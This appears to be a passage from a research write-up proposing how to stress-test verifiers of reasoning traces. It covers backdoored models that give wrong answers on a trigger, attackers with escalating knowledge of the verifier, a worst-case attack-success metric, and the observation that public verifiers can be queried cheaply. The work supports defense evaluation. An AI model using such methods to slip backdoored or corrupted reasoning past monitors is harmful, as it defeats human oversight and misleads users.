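A testable claim for a trace verifier might be: "If a developer who has the verifier's code and weights trains a model to give wrong answers to arithmetic questions that contain a trigger, the wrong answer will reach the user with an accepted trace on at most 10 of 200 new questions. The verifier will reject at most 1% of clean traces." The numbers are only examples.

To test it, the evaluators would do the following:

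1. Fix the goal. Count a success only if the attacker's answer reaches the user and the defense raises no alarm. Report planted steps separately, because Foerster and colleagues found that a model can write corrupted reasoning and still answer correctly.
2. Vary the attacker's knowledge. Start with verdicts only, then add step labels and scores, and finally the code, weights and training data. Allow each attacker to use everything available to the weaker ones. If more knowledge lowers the success rate, repair the attack.
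3. Test both orders of moves. One attacker trains a backdoored model with the finished defense in hand, and another writes prompts against it. If the defense retrains the model, do that after planting the backdoor.
4. Plot success against the number of queries and the number of separate runs, and continue until more of either stops helping. Include a control in which the attacker gets no feedback.
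5. Score each question by its worst result across all attacks and runs.
6. Check the attack on a verifier with a planted weakness. Give a copy of the verifier a known blind spot and confirm that the attack finds it.
7. Leave out whole families of attack, types of question, trace-writing models and kinds of trigger, first one at a time and then together. Run the strongest attack on what was left out, not just a fixed set of examples.
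8. Measure false alarms with the same settings, separately for each type of question. Use clean traces from several models, including traces with false starts and honest mistakes.
9. Pay outside testers, tell them how the defense works, and publish the attempts that succeed.

For the fifth step, let s(a, r, i, k) be 1 if attack a succeeds on question i in run r within k queries, and 0 otherwise. With n questions, the worst-case ASR is

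ASR(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over a and r of s(a, r, i, k).

Guo and colleagues ran their rewriting attack five times on every trace, so they already have the data to calculate this. Reporting it would replace the range of 26.7% to 100% with a single number.

People should also check a sample of the successes and failures by hand, because an attacker may accidentally remove the corruption while rewriting a trace, and the verifier is then right to accept it. Guo and colleagues require the corruption to remain but don't say who or what checks this. For Critical-CoT, another language model judges whether the planted step is still there.

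The false-alarm test needs more realistic traces. Two strong models had to agree on every label in TraceGuard's data, which probably removed many ambiguous steps. Ordinary reasoning is messier, which is why the filter Foerster and colleagues tried flagged so many clean examples. Even on TraceGuard's cleaner data, the Qwen verifier's false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the paper gives 7.0% in one place and 3.7% in another.

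Outsiders could test these defenses fairly cheaply. The code for both TraceGuard and Critical-CoT is public, and the smaller TraceGuard verifiers run on a single consumer graphics card. A tester or an attacker with one of those cards could make thousands of queries without asking the designers for access.
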